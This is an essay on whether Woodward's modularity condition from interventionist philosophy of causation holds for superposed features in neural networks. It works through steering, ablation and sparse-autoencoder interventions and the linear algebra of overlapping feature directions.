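# Woodward's modularity condition and superposed features in neural networks

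## Interventions on a network and features that share dimensions

Interventionism, an account of causation in the philosophy of science, treats a causal claim as a claim about what would happen if something changed the cause. For example, aspirin relieves headaches if changing only whether a person takes aspirin would change whether the headache goes away. In *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013), James Woodward, interventionism's best-known defender, connects it to how scientists analyze a system by disturbing one component at a time while the others keep working as before.

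Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, relies on the same procedure. Researchers change something inside a running network and, if the output changes, conclude that what they changed was a cause of it. The inference is easiest when they can change one thing inside the network without changing others. They may not be able to, because networks appear to store more properties of their input than they have separate dimensions for.

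### What counts as an intervention

Manipulating one thing and seeing another change is not enough to show that the first causes the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two examples. In the first, atmospheric pressure affects both barometer readings and storms, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. If an experimenter sets the barometer's dial at random, the correlation disappears. If she checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match, the correlation survives, and she might wrongly conclude that barometer readings cause storms. In the second, a drug is ineffective, but the act of administering it has a placebo effect. Patients given the drug recover better, but the placebo effect causes the improvement by a route that bypasses the drug.

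In Woodward's terms, an intervention is an idealised, unconfounded manipulation of X that affects Y, if at all, only through the change in X. It does not require a person to carry it out, since a natural process with the right causal profile also counts. Under Woodward's definition of cause, X causes Y in background conditions B if and only if some possible intervention on X, made in B, would change the value of Y or the probability distribution of Y. Because "manipulation" is itself a causal word, the account does not reduce causation to anything more basic, and most interventionists do not want it to.

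This definition is easy to satisfy. A causal claim holds only relative to B, so striking a match can cause ignition in a room with oxygen but not in a room without it. The definition also requires only one possible intervention, so it leaves open how much Y changes, by what formula, and whether the same change in X would have any effect in other circumstances. Woodward treats that last question separately, as the stability of a causal relation. His example of a very stable relation is the link between having more than forty copies of a short DNA repeat in the Huntingtin gene and developing Huntington's disease, which holds across nearly all environments and variations in the rest of the genome. Most links between genes and traits are much less stable. A claim about a language model can likewise satisfy the definition on one prompt and be of little use on another.

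In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply interventionism to language models using the stricter notion of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y *while all the other variables stay fixed*. In a drug trial, one can at least imagine what holding the other variables fixed would involve, but this is much less obvious for properties that share dimensions in a network.

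### Equations for a system, and for a network

Causal modellers usually represent a system as a set of structural equations, one for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes. In Woodward's toy example, a match lights a fire that boils some water. Ignition depends on striking and oxygen, the fire depends on ignition, and the boiling depends on the fire, with one equation for each effect. The equations run in one direction, so putting out the fire stops the boiling, but cooling the water doesn't affect the fire. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an intervention as replacing an equation. Soaking the match, for example, replaces the equation for ignition with one in which ignition never happens, regardless of striking and oxygen.

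Neural networks fit this format unusually well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations, one per layer:

H₁ = g₁(X),  H₂ = g₂(H₁),  Y = g₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of the network's first and second layers, and Y is the output. Setting a neuron in the second layer to zero replaces part of the equation for H₂. The system contains no noise, so the same intervention on the same input always gives the same result. Interpretability researchers therefore have exact equations and can repeat an experiment exactly, unlike a biologist who knocks out a gene. But their equations relate layers and neurons, and they have none for the properties they want to make claims about, such as the language of a text.

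Piecemeal intervention is informative when a system is modular, meaning that one can change or break one causal relation in it without altering the others. Woodward illustrates modularity with a Rube Goldberg machine in which opening the drawer of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book, through balls, strings and a toy bus. If someone cuts the string that releases the bus, the page no longer turns. But if they then push the bus down its ramp by hand, it still hits the ball at the bottom and sets off everything after it.

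### Features as directions

Given an input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of m numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with m dimensions, and interpretability researchers look for features in that space.

For causal questions, a feature is a property that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the field typically uses the word more loosely, for any meaningful information extractable from activations, without a strong commitment about what exists underneath. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third,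 admitted that it was slightly circular, and advised against settling on a definition too early. So there is no agreed list of candidate causes, even in principle.

There is more agreement about the format. Many features seem to correspond to directions in activation space. A well-known early sign came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if the space had a direction for gender. On this picture the activation vector h is a sum,

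h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is its feature direction. The property itself may be a complicated function of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, is a plain sum. To get a value back, a later layer or a researcher can take the inner product of h with the feature's direction, which gives a number known as a read-out.

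If the directions are all perpendicular and of unit length, every read-out returns exactly the value of its own feature. But a space with m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In a plane with two perpendicular directions, for example, any third must point partly along or partly against at least one of them. So if a layer has directions for more features than it has dimensions, some of those directions must overlap, however training arranges them. The read-out for one feature then includes a contribution from others, which is the interference.

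Two facts make it workable for features to share dimensions. First, the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the overlaps between features can be small. Second, many features are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. A text is rarely in French, about baseball and written in legal boilerplate all at once, so overlapping features seldom interfere, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out much of the small interference that remains.

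### What superposition is, and what it is not

Superposition is the name for storage of this kind. "More features than dimensions" is the usual gloss, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, adopt a more exact definition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

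1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning any procedure that turns activations back into feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

The smallest example in the survey encodes two on/off features in one dimension. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1, so h = f₁ − f₂. When only one feature is on, the sign of h shows which one. When both are on, they cancel and h is zero, just as when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this cancellation has probability p². For rare features p² is very small, so a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features nearly perfectly. A linear decoder can account for at most half of the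 variance of either feature, however rare they are. Whether two features can be recovered therefore depends on the inputs and the decoder as well as the geometry.

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, but these can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features in a two-dimensional layer, each lying along the axis of its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't overlap, and rotating them back exactly restores the original arrangement.

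When two feature directions are orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes, changing one neuron disturbs both features, but moving the activations along one feature direction leaves the read-out of the other unchanged. Using the feature directions as axes therefore removes the mixing. If the feature directions themselves overlap, no rotation can remove the overlap, because rotations preserve inner products.

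The overlap between features can also reflect patterns in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Where compression was tight, or where training penalised large weights, words that tend to occur together ended up with partly aligned directions. This overlap helps the network reconstruct the records, because the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. If language models do the same, a feature will often overlap with features related to it in meaning, which would make their effects harder to tell apart.

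Researchers have to infer how much of this happens in large models. They had already speculated about superposition when Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 in toy models, which were tiny networks trained on artificial data with features the experimenters had chosen. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the data was 90 per cent sparse, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

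Researchers don't know a trained language model's features beforehand, so they can't simply inspect the features' directions, and the evidence for superposition is suggestive. In work from 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases, while a sum of three such neurons picks out the compound almost perfectly. They took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons, which a survey by Shi and colleagues counts as still untested. Large models seem to track so many properties of text that it would be surprising if they made no use of superposition, but it is much harder to say how much they use it and which features it involves.

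### How researchers set a feature

Reading a feature off a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers intervene on the network, mostly in one of three ways.

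Steering means adding a multiple of a feature direction to the activations at an intermediate layer, then running the later layers on the result. A researcher might add the direction for French and check whether the model switches to French. Miller and colleagues model idealised steering as an intervention that raises one feature's value by a fixed amount δ and leaves the values of all other features unchanged.

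In an ablation, researchers set one or more neurons to zero, or delete the part of the activation vector along a feature direction, and see what gets worse. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated one neuron that detects French text, the model's prediction error rose by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may spread the feature over many neurons, so the smaller effect does not necessarily mean that French matters less there. Millière and Buckner warn that ablations are hard to interpret when representations are distributed in this way.

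The most fine-grained method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, is a candidate feature. Researchers change the value of a latent, convert the result back into activations and let the model continue. In a word problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year, Miller and colleagues swapped the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624.

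Such a clean edit took some preparation. Miller and colleagues first retrained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlap between its directions, then fine-tuned the language model around it. They did this because in ordinary models, changing one feature also changes the influence of the features aligned with it, which makes the effect of steering ambiguous.

Suppose a researcher steers an ordinary model along the direction for French, and the output changes. Suppose this direction overlaps with the one for "this text is about Paris", so steering also raises the read-out for Paris. The output may have changed because of French, Paris, or both, which puts the researcher in much the same position as the experimenter whose drug came with a placebo effect. She could try to cancel the effect on Paris, but a correction along that direction will affect whatever else overlaps with it. It is therefore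 unclear what an experiment shows about one feature when setting that feature also moves others.

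## What the modularity condition requires

Modularity requires that replacing one of the rules connecting a system's parts leave the other rules unchanged. The values those rules produce can still change. For example, when a researcher steers a model towards French and its next word changes, values in the later layers must have changed too. Philosophers have stated the condition for equations and for probabilities, and machine learning has its own versions. All these versions differ in ways that affect what a steering experiment can show.

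### Modularity in equations

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, stated modularity for systems of structural equations. Write the equation for each variable as

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, known as its parents, and Uᵢ for influences from outside the model. The system is modular if, for any group of its variables, there is some range of values such that setting the group to values in that range by intervention leaves every other equation unchanged. The intervention replaces the equation of each variable in the group with a constant, Xₖ = xₖ. Every variable outside the group keeps its function fᵢ.

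Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), as quoted in Vervoort's *The Manipulability Account of Causation applied to Physical Systems* (2011), states the condition more briefly. It must be possible to replace any one equation, by intervening on the variable it determines, without disrupting the others. This wording omits the range, which matters because most of the equations scientists use hold only within some range.

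Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives the example of a block sliding down a tilted plane. If the block has mass m, the plane has angle φ, g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the roughness of the surfaces, then

N = mg cos φ,  F = μN,  a = g sin φ − F/m

where N is the force pressing the block and the plane together, F is the friction and a is the block's acceleration. The equation F = μN holds for moderate values of N and fails for very large ones. It still describes a causal relation, because within its range one can control the friction by controlling N.

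Modularity requires an equation to hold when an intervention replaces some *other* equation. This is different from holding when an intervention changes the equation's own inputs, such as N in F = μN. Cartwright (2009), in a commentary on the 1999 paper, notes that Hausman and Woodward call that property "level invariance". Greasing the plane lowers μ and so changes the equation for friction, but it doesn't change the gravitational pull on the block. Moving the plane somewhere with weaker gravity changes N, and with it the amount of friction, but F is still equal to μN.

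Woodward's book also has a three-variable example, which shows that a set of equations can fit the data perfectly and still not be modular. Suppose that

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Either equation for Z works for someone who only observes the system, since both give the same values. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, the rewritten equation is Z = 7X + W. Suppose the original pair describes the real mechanisms. If someone then sets Y to zero, Z rises by 1 for each unit of X, instead of the 7 given by the rewritten equation. Replacing the equation for Y has changed the coefficient of X in the rewritten equation for Z, so the rewritten pair is not modular. If the rewritten pair described the real mechanisms, the original pair would fail instead, so finding out which pair is right requires an experiment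 on Y.

Vervoort disputes this example. He argues that equations in physics are usually coupled, meaning that they share variables, so changing one variable changes the others. Since the first equation can be rearranged as X = (Y − U)/a, he reasons, setting Y would also change X. But this keeps an equation that the intervention was supposed to replace. Once someone has set Y from outside, Y no longer depends on X, and its value implies nothing about X. Vervoort keeps the equation because a is a constant of the physical system, which nobody can set to zero. That is a good reason not to read every equation in a physics textbook as a structural equation, but it hardly applies to neural networks, where overwriting an activation in the second layer leaves the first layer unchanged.

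### Modularity in probabilities

Many systems have no exact equations, only probabilities. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, restated their position after criticism from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. For two distinct variables X and Y, the probabilistic version of modularity is

P(Y | PA_Y) = P(Y | PA_Y, set X)

The formula means that once we know the values of Y's direct causes, learning that someone has set X does not change the probabilities for Y. It applies to one pair of X and Y at a time, whereas the equation version covers interventions on any group of variables.

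Machine-learning researchers more often start from the joint distribution of all the variables and split it into one term per variable. For the three variables above,

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X) · P(Y | X) · P(Z | X, Y)

Setting Y to the value y deletes the middle term and leaves the others alone:

P(X, Z | set Y = y) = P(X) · P(Z | X, Y = y)

A milder intervention, such as one that makes high values of Y more likely, would change the middle term without deleting it. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* proves that the general form of this rule, the truncated product formula, is equivalent to a condition that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had stated for each variable separately. Pearl's condition is that the distribution of a variable given its parents stays the same under interventions on other variables. A modeller can therefore check a large causal model one variable at a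 time, then use the formula to predict the results of interventions from data collected without intervening.

This is close to the equation version for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. The activations that feed into a neuron determine its value, so every conditional probability inside the network is zero or one, and the only randomness is in which inputs the network receives.

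Machine learning also has a more demanding principle, called independent causal mechanisms. According to *Assumptions for Causal Inference*, a chapter of the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*, the process that generates data consists of modules that neither influence nor provide information about each other. For example, what we see of an object depends on the object, the lighting and our viewpoint. Walking around the object changes what we see but does not affect the object or the lighting. One module's output can feed into another, as long as the modules themselves stay independent.

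The "influence" half of this principle is roughly modularity, and the "inform" half is a further requirement. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf made that requirement precise in 2010 in terms of description length. If mechanisms are independent, the shortest description of all of them together should be no shorter than their separate shortest descriptions combined. If it were shorter, knowing one mechanism would help to describe another. Trained networks plausibly satisfy the "influence" half but not the "inform" half. Editing one layer's weights doesn't change the next layer's weights, but training adjusted both layers together, so each probably contains information about the other.

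### Variables that can be set separately

All of these conditions presuppose variables that one can intervene on separately. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2015), Woodward named this presupposition independent fixability. A set of variables satisfies it if an intervention can set each variable to any of its values, whatever values other interventions give to the rest. A combination of values counts as possible if no definition, logical or mathematical truth, or similar non-causal tie rules it out, even if no one has the equipment to produce it.

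In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) traces modularity to the idea that each effect in a system must be able to take any value in its range, whatever values the other effects take. This is nearly the same idea as independent fixability. But independent fixability is a condition on variables and modularity on equations, and a system can meet either condition without the other.

Variables can be independently fixable even when the equations relating them are not modular. For example, X, Y and Z could be three separate quantities that an experimenter can set in any combination. The rewritten equations above, Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W, are still not modular, because they misdescribe how the three quantities are connected.

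Equations can also be modular when independent fixability fails. Suppose a farmer plants W per cent of a field with wheat and B per cent with barley, and earns an income of M = 3W + 2B. Taxes and subsidies can also set income separately. W and B can each be anything from 0 to 100, but they cannot both be 60, so independent fixability fails. If the farmer never plans to give either crop more than half the field, though, an intervention can set W anywhere between 0 and 50 without altering how the farmer chooses B or how the crops produce income. The same holds for B. The equations are therefore modular in the 1999 sense, which requires this only for some range of values. If an intervention sets W to 80, only 20 per cent of the field is left, so a farmer who had planned more barley than that has to plant less.

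The failure is worse if one variable is defined in terms of others. Let T be the total of two items on a bill, X and Y. Then no intervention can set T to 10 while X is 2 and Y is 3. The equation T = X + Y looks like the others but describes no mechanism, and nobody can replace it while X, Y and T keep their meanings. This is a problem for Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which requires holding all the other variables fixed. According to Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Woodward answered in 2015 that experimenters need not hold variables fixed if they have non-causal ties of this kind. Baetu objects that this allows fat-handed interventions, which change more than their target.

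It therefore helps to check whether a network's features can take their values in any combination before asking whether their equations are modular. If some combinations are impossible, that may reflect the choice of variables more than the network.

### Why distinct mechanisms should be separately changeable

In his 2002 paper, Woodward argues that part of what it means for a system's components to be distinct is that each can be changed separately. If every change to the rule governing one supposed component also changes the rule governing another, he takes this as a sign that the division into components is wrong.

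His main reason is that components are useful for prediction. Someone who knows how each part of a machine behaves can work out what will happen if one part changes, by combining its new behaviour with the old behaviour of the rest. For example, attaching a hanging weight to the sliding block with a rope and pulley adds a third force. The rules for gravity and friction stay the same, so one can calculate the new motion without studying the block from scratch. If adding the rope also changed the rule for friction, the old analysis would not help.

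Experiments that break one thing at a time, such as ablations, rely on the same assumption. Woodward's example is the gene network that controls early development in sea urchin embryos. Biologists mapped it by disrupting genes one by one and recording what else changed. In 2002 he was sceptical of psychologists' box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind because they rarely came with evidence that the boxes could be changed separately.

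By 2013 Woodward had softened his position, calling a description of a system modular *to the extent* that each of its generalisations stays at least somewhat stable when others change. This can vary with the kind of change and with the description. He suggests that a description of the brain in terms of "cognitive judgement" and "emotion" might be highly non-modular, while a description of its individual neurons is more modular. Asking whether a network is modular therefore requires specifying which variables and interventions are meant.

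He also treats being mechanical as a matter of degree, because an explanation can have some mechanical features without others. Besides modularity, he looks for intermediate steps that are more stable than the overall behaviour, and for an outcome that depends on fine details of the parts and their arrangement. For example, bacteria that swim towards food adapt to a steady level of it. One model explains this adaptation by an exact balance of chemicals, including a particular amount of an enzyme called CheR. A rival model, which experiments favour, explains it across a wide range of CheR levels. The rival model is less mechanical because the exact quantities matter less, but it still has identifiable parts with stable relations between them.

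The parts of a modular machine are usually in different places. Woodward says that modularity is less likely without separation in space or time, though such separation does not guarantee it. Features in superposition use the same neurons at the same time, so they lack the usual sign that two mechanisms can be changed separately.

### What does not count as a failure

A change in a downstream value is not evidence against modularity. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when there is lactose to digest. A regulatory gene produces a repressor that blocks the enzyme genes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. Cells with a broken regulatory gene make the enzymes all the time, but their enzyme genes still respond to the repressor in the same way. Woodward describes biologists introducing working genes into mutant cells that lack both the repressor and one of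 the enzymes. The cells make the enzyme for a while, then stop as the repressor builds up.

A missing effect also does not show that modularity has failed. In many experiments, disabling a gene that normally contributes to a trait produces no visible change, because a back-up gene takes over. Woodward points out that this is compatible with modularity as long as the back-up gene's relation to the trait stays the same. Researchers can find the back-up gene by disabling the first gene and varying the second.

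Interaction between two causes of one effect is easier to mistake for a failure. In Woodward's match example, with S, O and I equal to 1 for striking, oxygen and ignition, and 0 otherwise, the equation for ignition is

I = S · O

Removing the oxygen changes the effect of striking the match, but it doesn't change the equation, or the equations for the fire and the boiling water. Woodward insists on this point because biology is full of non-linear relations, and a condition that excluded them would be of little use there. The point matters at least as much for neural networks, whose layers are non-linear by design. If steering towards French changes the output only on legal texts, a later layer may simply be combining the two properties. Modularity has not failed as long as one function of both properties gives the right output in every combination.

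Woodward's example of a genuine failure of modularity is a hypothetical gene network described by the biologist Ralph Greenspan. Disabling one gene reorganises the whole network. Links between other genes disappear or change and new links form, even though the intervention targeted only the one gene.

A modeller could still redescribe this case as interaction. If disabling gene G changes how gene A affects gene B, she can add G to the equation for B so that it covers both situations. Sometimes this is right, because the old model left out a cause. But if she has to add G to nearly every equation, and do the same for each of the other genes, nearly every gene in the model will depend on nearly every other. The model may still be formally modular, but it no longer has parts with their own behaviour, so it loses what made modularity useful.

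### Cutting a variable off and adding to it

Woodward's full definition of an intervention, as Baetu quotes it, includes a clause that matters for steering. It requires the intervention to act as a switch, so that at certain settings the variable X depends only on the intervention and not on its other causes. Causal modellers call this a hard or arrow-breaking intervention. Baetu notes that most biomedical experiments don't use hard interventions. For example, making a cell overexpress a gene raises the amount of the gene's product without fixing it at a chosen level. Such interventions are soft, because the variable's usual causes still affect it.

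Cartwright draws a related distinction between two ways in which a system can be modular. In one, it is possible to replace the law for any one effect with a law that fixes its value. In the other, each effect has a cause of its own whose influence adds to whatever its other causes are doing:

x₁ = u₁
x₂ = a₂₁x₁ + u₂
x₃ = a₃₁x₁ + a₃₂x₂ + u₃

Here each u affects one variable directly, and the u's vary independently of each other. To test whether x₂ causes x₃, an experimenter changes u₂ and holds the other u's fixed. If u₂ goes up by δ, x₃ goes up by a₃₂δ, and x₂ still depends on x₁. Cartwright denies that causal systems must in general have such extra causes, but steering provides one artificially. It adds δ to a feature while the earlier layers contribute to that feature as usual.

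The question of whether this difference matters arose in a dispute over what can be proved from modularity. Hausman and Woodward wanted to derive the causal Markov condition from it. Under this condition, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. For instance, once we know the atmospheric pressure, the barometer reading gives us no further information about whether there will be a storm. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward argue that violations would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

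Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman and Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, replied that Hausman and Woodward's argument is invalid, and that its conclusion is in any case substantially weaker than the Markov condition. He traced the invalidity to their statement of modularity in terms of pairwise independence and arrow-breaking interventions. He thought restating modularity would make the argument valid but doubted that the result would offer much new insight. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, also judged the proof invalid.

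Checking variables only in pairs can miss a dependence among three of them. When two fair coins are tossed, there are three facts to record, namely how the first coin landed, how the second landed and whether they match. Any two of these are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Arrow-breaking is a problem because it cuts a variable X off from its causes, while the Markov condition concerns undisturbed systems, in which every variable still responds to its causes. A premise about what happens when X is cut off does not by itself settle what happens when X varies in the ordinary way.

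Steering also leaves the arrows in place, so a version of modularity stated only for hard interventions does not automatically cover it. On a single input, however, steering can match a hard intervention. If a feature has the value 2, adding 3 to it has the same consequences as setting it to 5, provided that nothing else changes, because the later layers receive the same activations either way.

Setting the French feature to 5 on every prompt makes its value independent of the text. Adding 3 leaves the feature higher on French prompts than on English ones, so it remains correlated with everything else that distinguishes French prompts. A researcher who compares steered prompts with each other can mistake this existing correlation for an effect of steering, so she needs to compare each prompt with its own unsteered run. Even then, the effect of adding 3 can vary between prompts. If a later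 neuron responds only when the feature exceeds 4, adding 3 has no effect on that neuron when the feature starts at 0 but switches it on when the feature starts at 2. An average over prompts would mix the two cases.

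## What setting one feature does to the others

How much steering one feature changes the read-outs of others depends on the angles between their directions. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works, and the calculations extend to a layer of realistic size.

### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues use this example to study how well a decoder can recover features. The directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unit vectors in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. Feature values are never negative. The steering calculations below are not from their survey and need only arithmetic.

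The read-out for feature 1 is the inner product of w₁ with the activation vector h:

r₁ = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃

The other two read-outs follow the same pattern. If only feature 2 is active, with the value 1, the read-outs are (−1/2, 1, −1/2). The decoder then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, giving the correct result, (0, 1, 0). This works for any single feature at any value, so two dimensions can store three features perfectly as long as only one is active at a time.

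Now suppose a researcher also wants to set feature 1 to 1, and adds one unit of w₁. This raises the first read-out by 1 and lowers each of the others by 1/2, which gives (1/2, 1/2, −1). Feature 1 reaches only half its intended value, and feature 2 drops from 1 to 1/2. If she adds two units instead, the read-outs are (3/2, 0, −3/2), with feature 2 reduced to 0.

Adding the same vector is harmless if only feature 1 is active, because it pushes the other two read-outs further below zero and the ReLU still turns them into zeros. But if features 2 and 3 are both active at 1, adding one unit of w₁ makes the activation vector zero, because the three directions cancel. Steering towards feature 1 then removes the other two features without turning feature 1 on. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

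| Feature values before | Vector added | Read-outs after | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 0) | w₁ | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2w₁ | (3/2, 0, −3/2) | (3/2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | w₁ | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | w₁ | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The distortion in the first row can also occur without steering. If the input itself had activated features 1 and 2 at 1, the activations would also have been w₁ + w₂, with the same read-outs. Adding w₁ changed the feature values from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), exactly as the researcher wanted, but it changed all three read-outs. It is therefore a fat-handed intervention on the first read-out, since it also changes the second, which may affect the output independently of the first.

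A better decoder can undo the mixing by subtracting the smallest of the three read-outs from each of them and then multiplying by 2/3. This turns (1/2, 1/2, −1) into (1, 1, 0) and (3/2, 0, −3/2) into (2, 1, 0), which are the correct feature values. The method works whenever at least one of the three features is off. The damage from steering therefore depends partly on how later layers read the activations. A layer that uses only inner products and a ReLU loses feature 2, but a layer that also compares the read-outs can keep it.

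### Why the read-outs constrain each other

The three directions add up to zero, so for any activation vector h,

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = ⟨w₁ + w₂ + w₃, h⟩ = 0

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. No intervention on the activations can set all three read-outs to 1, or set one to 1 and the others to 0. Any two of them determine the third, just as two items on a bill determine the total. Since this tie is mathematical and not causal, the three read-outs fail independent fixability.

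A researcher can still set any two of the three read-outs. If she wants r₁ and r₂ both to equal 1, then r₃ has to be −2, and the only activation vector with these read-outs is −2w₃, which equals 2w₁ + 2w₂. The encoder would produce this vector for feature values of (2, 2, 0), or for any values obtained by adding the same amount to all three, such as (3, 3, 1). If feature 3 is off, (2, 2, 0) is the only possibility. Setting both simple read-outs to 1 therefore means doubling the feature values, and a layer that uses the better decoder will respond as if both features were at 2.

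If feature 2 starts at 1 and the others at 0, the vector she has to add is 2w₁ + w₂. This points along the part of w₁ that is perpendicular to w₂, so adding it changes the first read-out and not the second, but it also takes the third from −1/2 to −2. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) explores the same technique, called orthogonalising, in language models, aiming to reduce interference between a steering direction for giving in to a user without good reason and one for changing an answer when there is good reason.

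The ReLU loosens the constraint. A researcher can produce any combination of rectified read-outs in which at least one is zero. For example, she gets (4, 7, 0) by setting the linear read-outs to (4, 7, −11). She still cannot make all three rectified read-outs positive, because three numbers that add up to zero cannot all be positive.

### More features than dimensions

For d features in m dimensions, let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Then h = Wf, and the read-outs are

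r = Wᵀh = WᵀWf

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the read-out for feature i. In the example, this matrix has 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Without interference, the off-diagonal entries would all be 0.

Since h consists of m numbers, WᵀW has rank at most m, and the read-outs can vary in at most m independent ways. If d is larger than m, the read-outs satisfy at least d − m independent equations however the researcher changes the activations. With three features in two dimensions, the only such equation is r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 0.

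No choice of linear read-out makes all d features separately settable, because if the columns of a matrix V are the new read-out directions, VᵀW still has rank at most m. Shi and colleagues work out the best linear read-out for features that vary independently on every input. For the three directions in the plane, it multiplies each original read-out by 2/3, so one unit of w₁ changes the read-outs by (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) instead of (1, −1/2, −1/2). This reduces the signal as well as the interference.

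A researcher cannot set every feature's read-out independently when there are more features than dimensions, but overlap alone does not prevent this. Two directions in a plane at 60 degrees overlap, so plain steering along one also changes the other's read-out. A researcher can still give the two read-outs any pair of values by choosing a suitable vector. Elhage and colleagues define superposition by a stronger condition than overlap, that WᵀW is not invertible, which means that the read-outs alone do not determine the feature values. Prieto and colleagues' definition also covers overlapping sets small enough to avoid this problem.

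### Active sets that a researcher can control

On any one input, most features are off, so she may only need to control the active set and whichever feature she wants to add to it. Let S be this combined set, with k features. If their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the k read-outs can take any values at all. To change them by a list of amounts Δ, she adds

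v = W_S (W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹ Δ

where W_S contains only the directions in S. For features 1 and 2 in the example, with Δ = (3/2, 0), the formula gives 2w₁ + w₂, the vector found above. Since m dimensions have room for at most m linearly independent directions, k can be at most m.

Setting feature values is simpler than setting read-outs. If the directions in S are linearly independent, only one set of values for those features can produce a given h. Adding δw₁ therefore raises feature 1 by δ and leaves the other features in S unchanged, without a correction. This happened when the better decoder recovered (1, 1, 0).

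The set of features tested for linear independence must include the one the researcher wants to change. In the plane, w₂ and w₃ are linearly independent, so she can control features 2 and 3 separately when only those two are active. If she then tries to add feature 1, she cannot set it separately, because the three directions are linearly dependent. Whether she can set a feature separately, and which vector does so, may therefore change from one prompt to the next.

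Nearly parallel directions are a problem even when they are linearly independent. Suppose two unit directions have inner product c, and the researcher wants to raise one read-out by 1 while holding the other fixed. The shortest vector that does this has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.15 for c = 0.5 and 7.1 for c = 0.99. A longer vector generally has larger effects on features outside the set, which are not held fixed.

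If she can tolerate small errors, she doesn't need a separate formula for every active set. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) for inputs with at most k active features. A single linear read-out can recover all of them to within a fixed error if the encoder is designed for this and the layer's width is roughly proportional to k² times the logarithm of d. The number of possible features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. The rank argument still holds, because it concerns exact control over every combination of read-outs.

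### How much overlap there has to be

When d exceeds m, the total squared overlap between unit-length directions cannot fall below a certain level:

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ d(d − m)/m

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The proof uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the factors by which this matrix stretches vectors along certain directions. The eigenvalues add up to d, because the matrix has d ones on its diagonal, and at most m eigenvalues are non-zero. Their squares therefore add up to at least d²/m, with equality when there are m equal non-zero eigenvalues. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. Subtracting d for the diagonal entries leaves at least d(d − m)/m.

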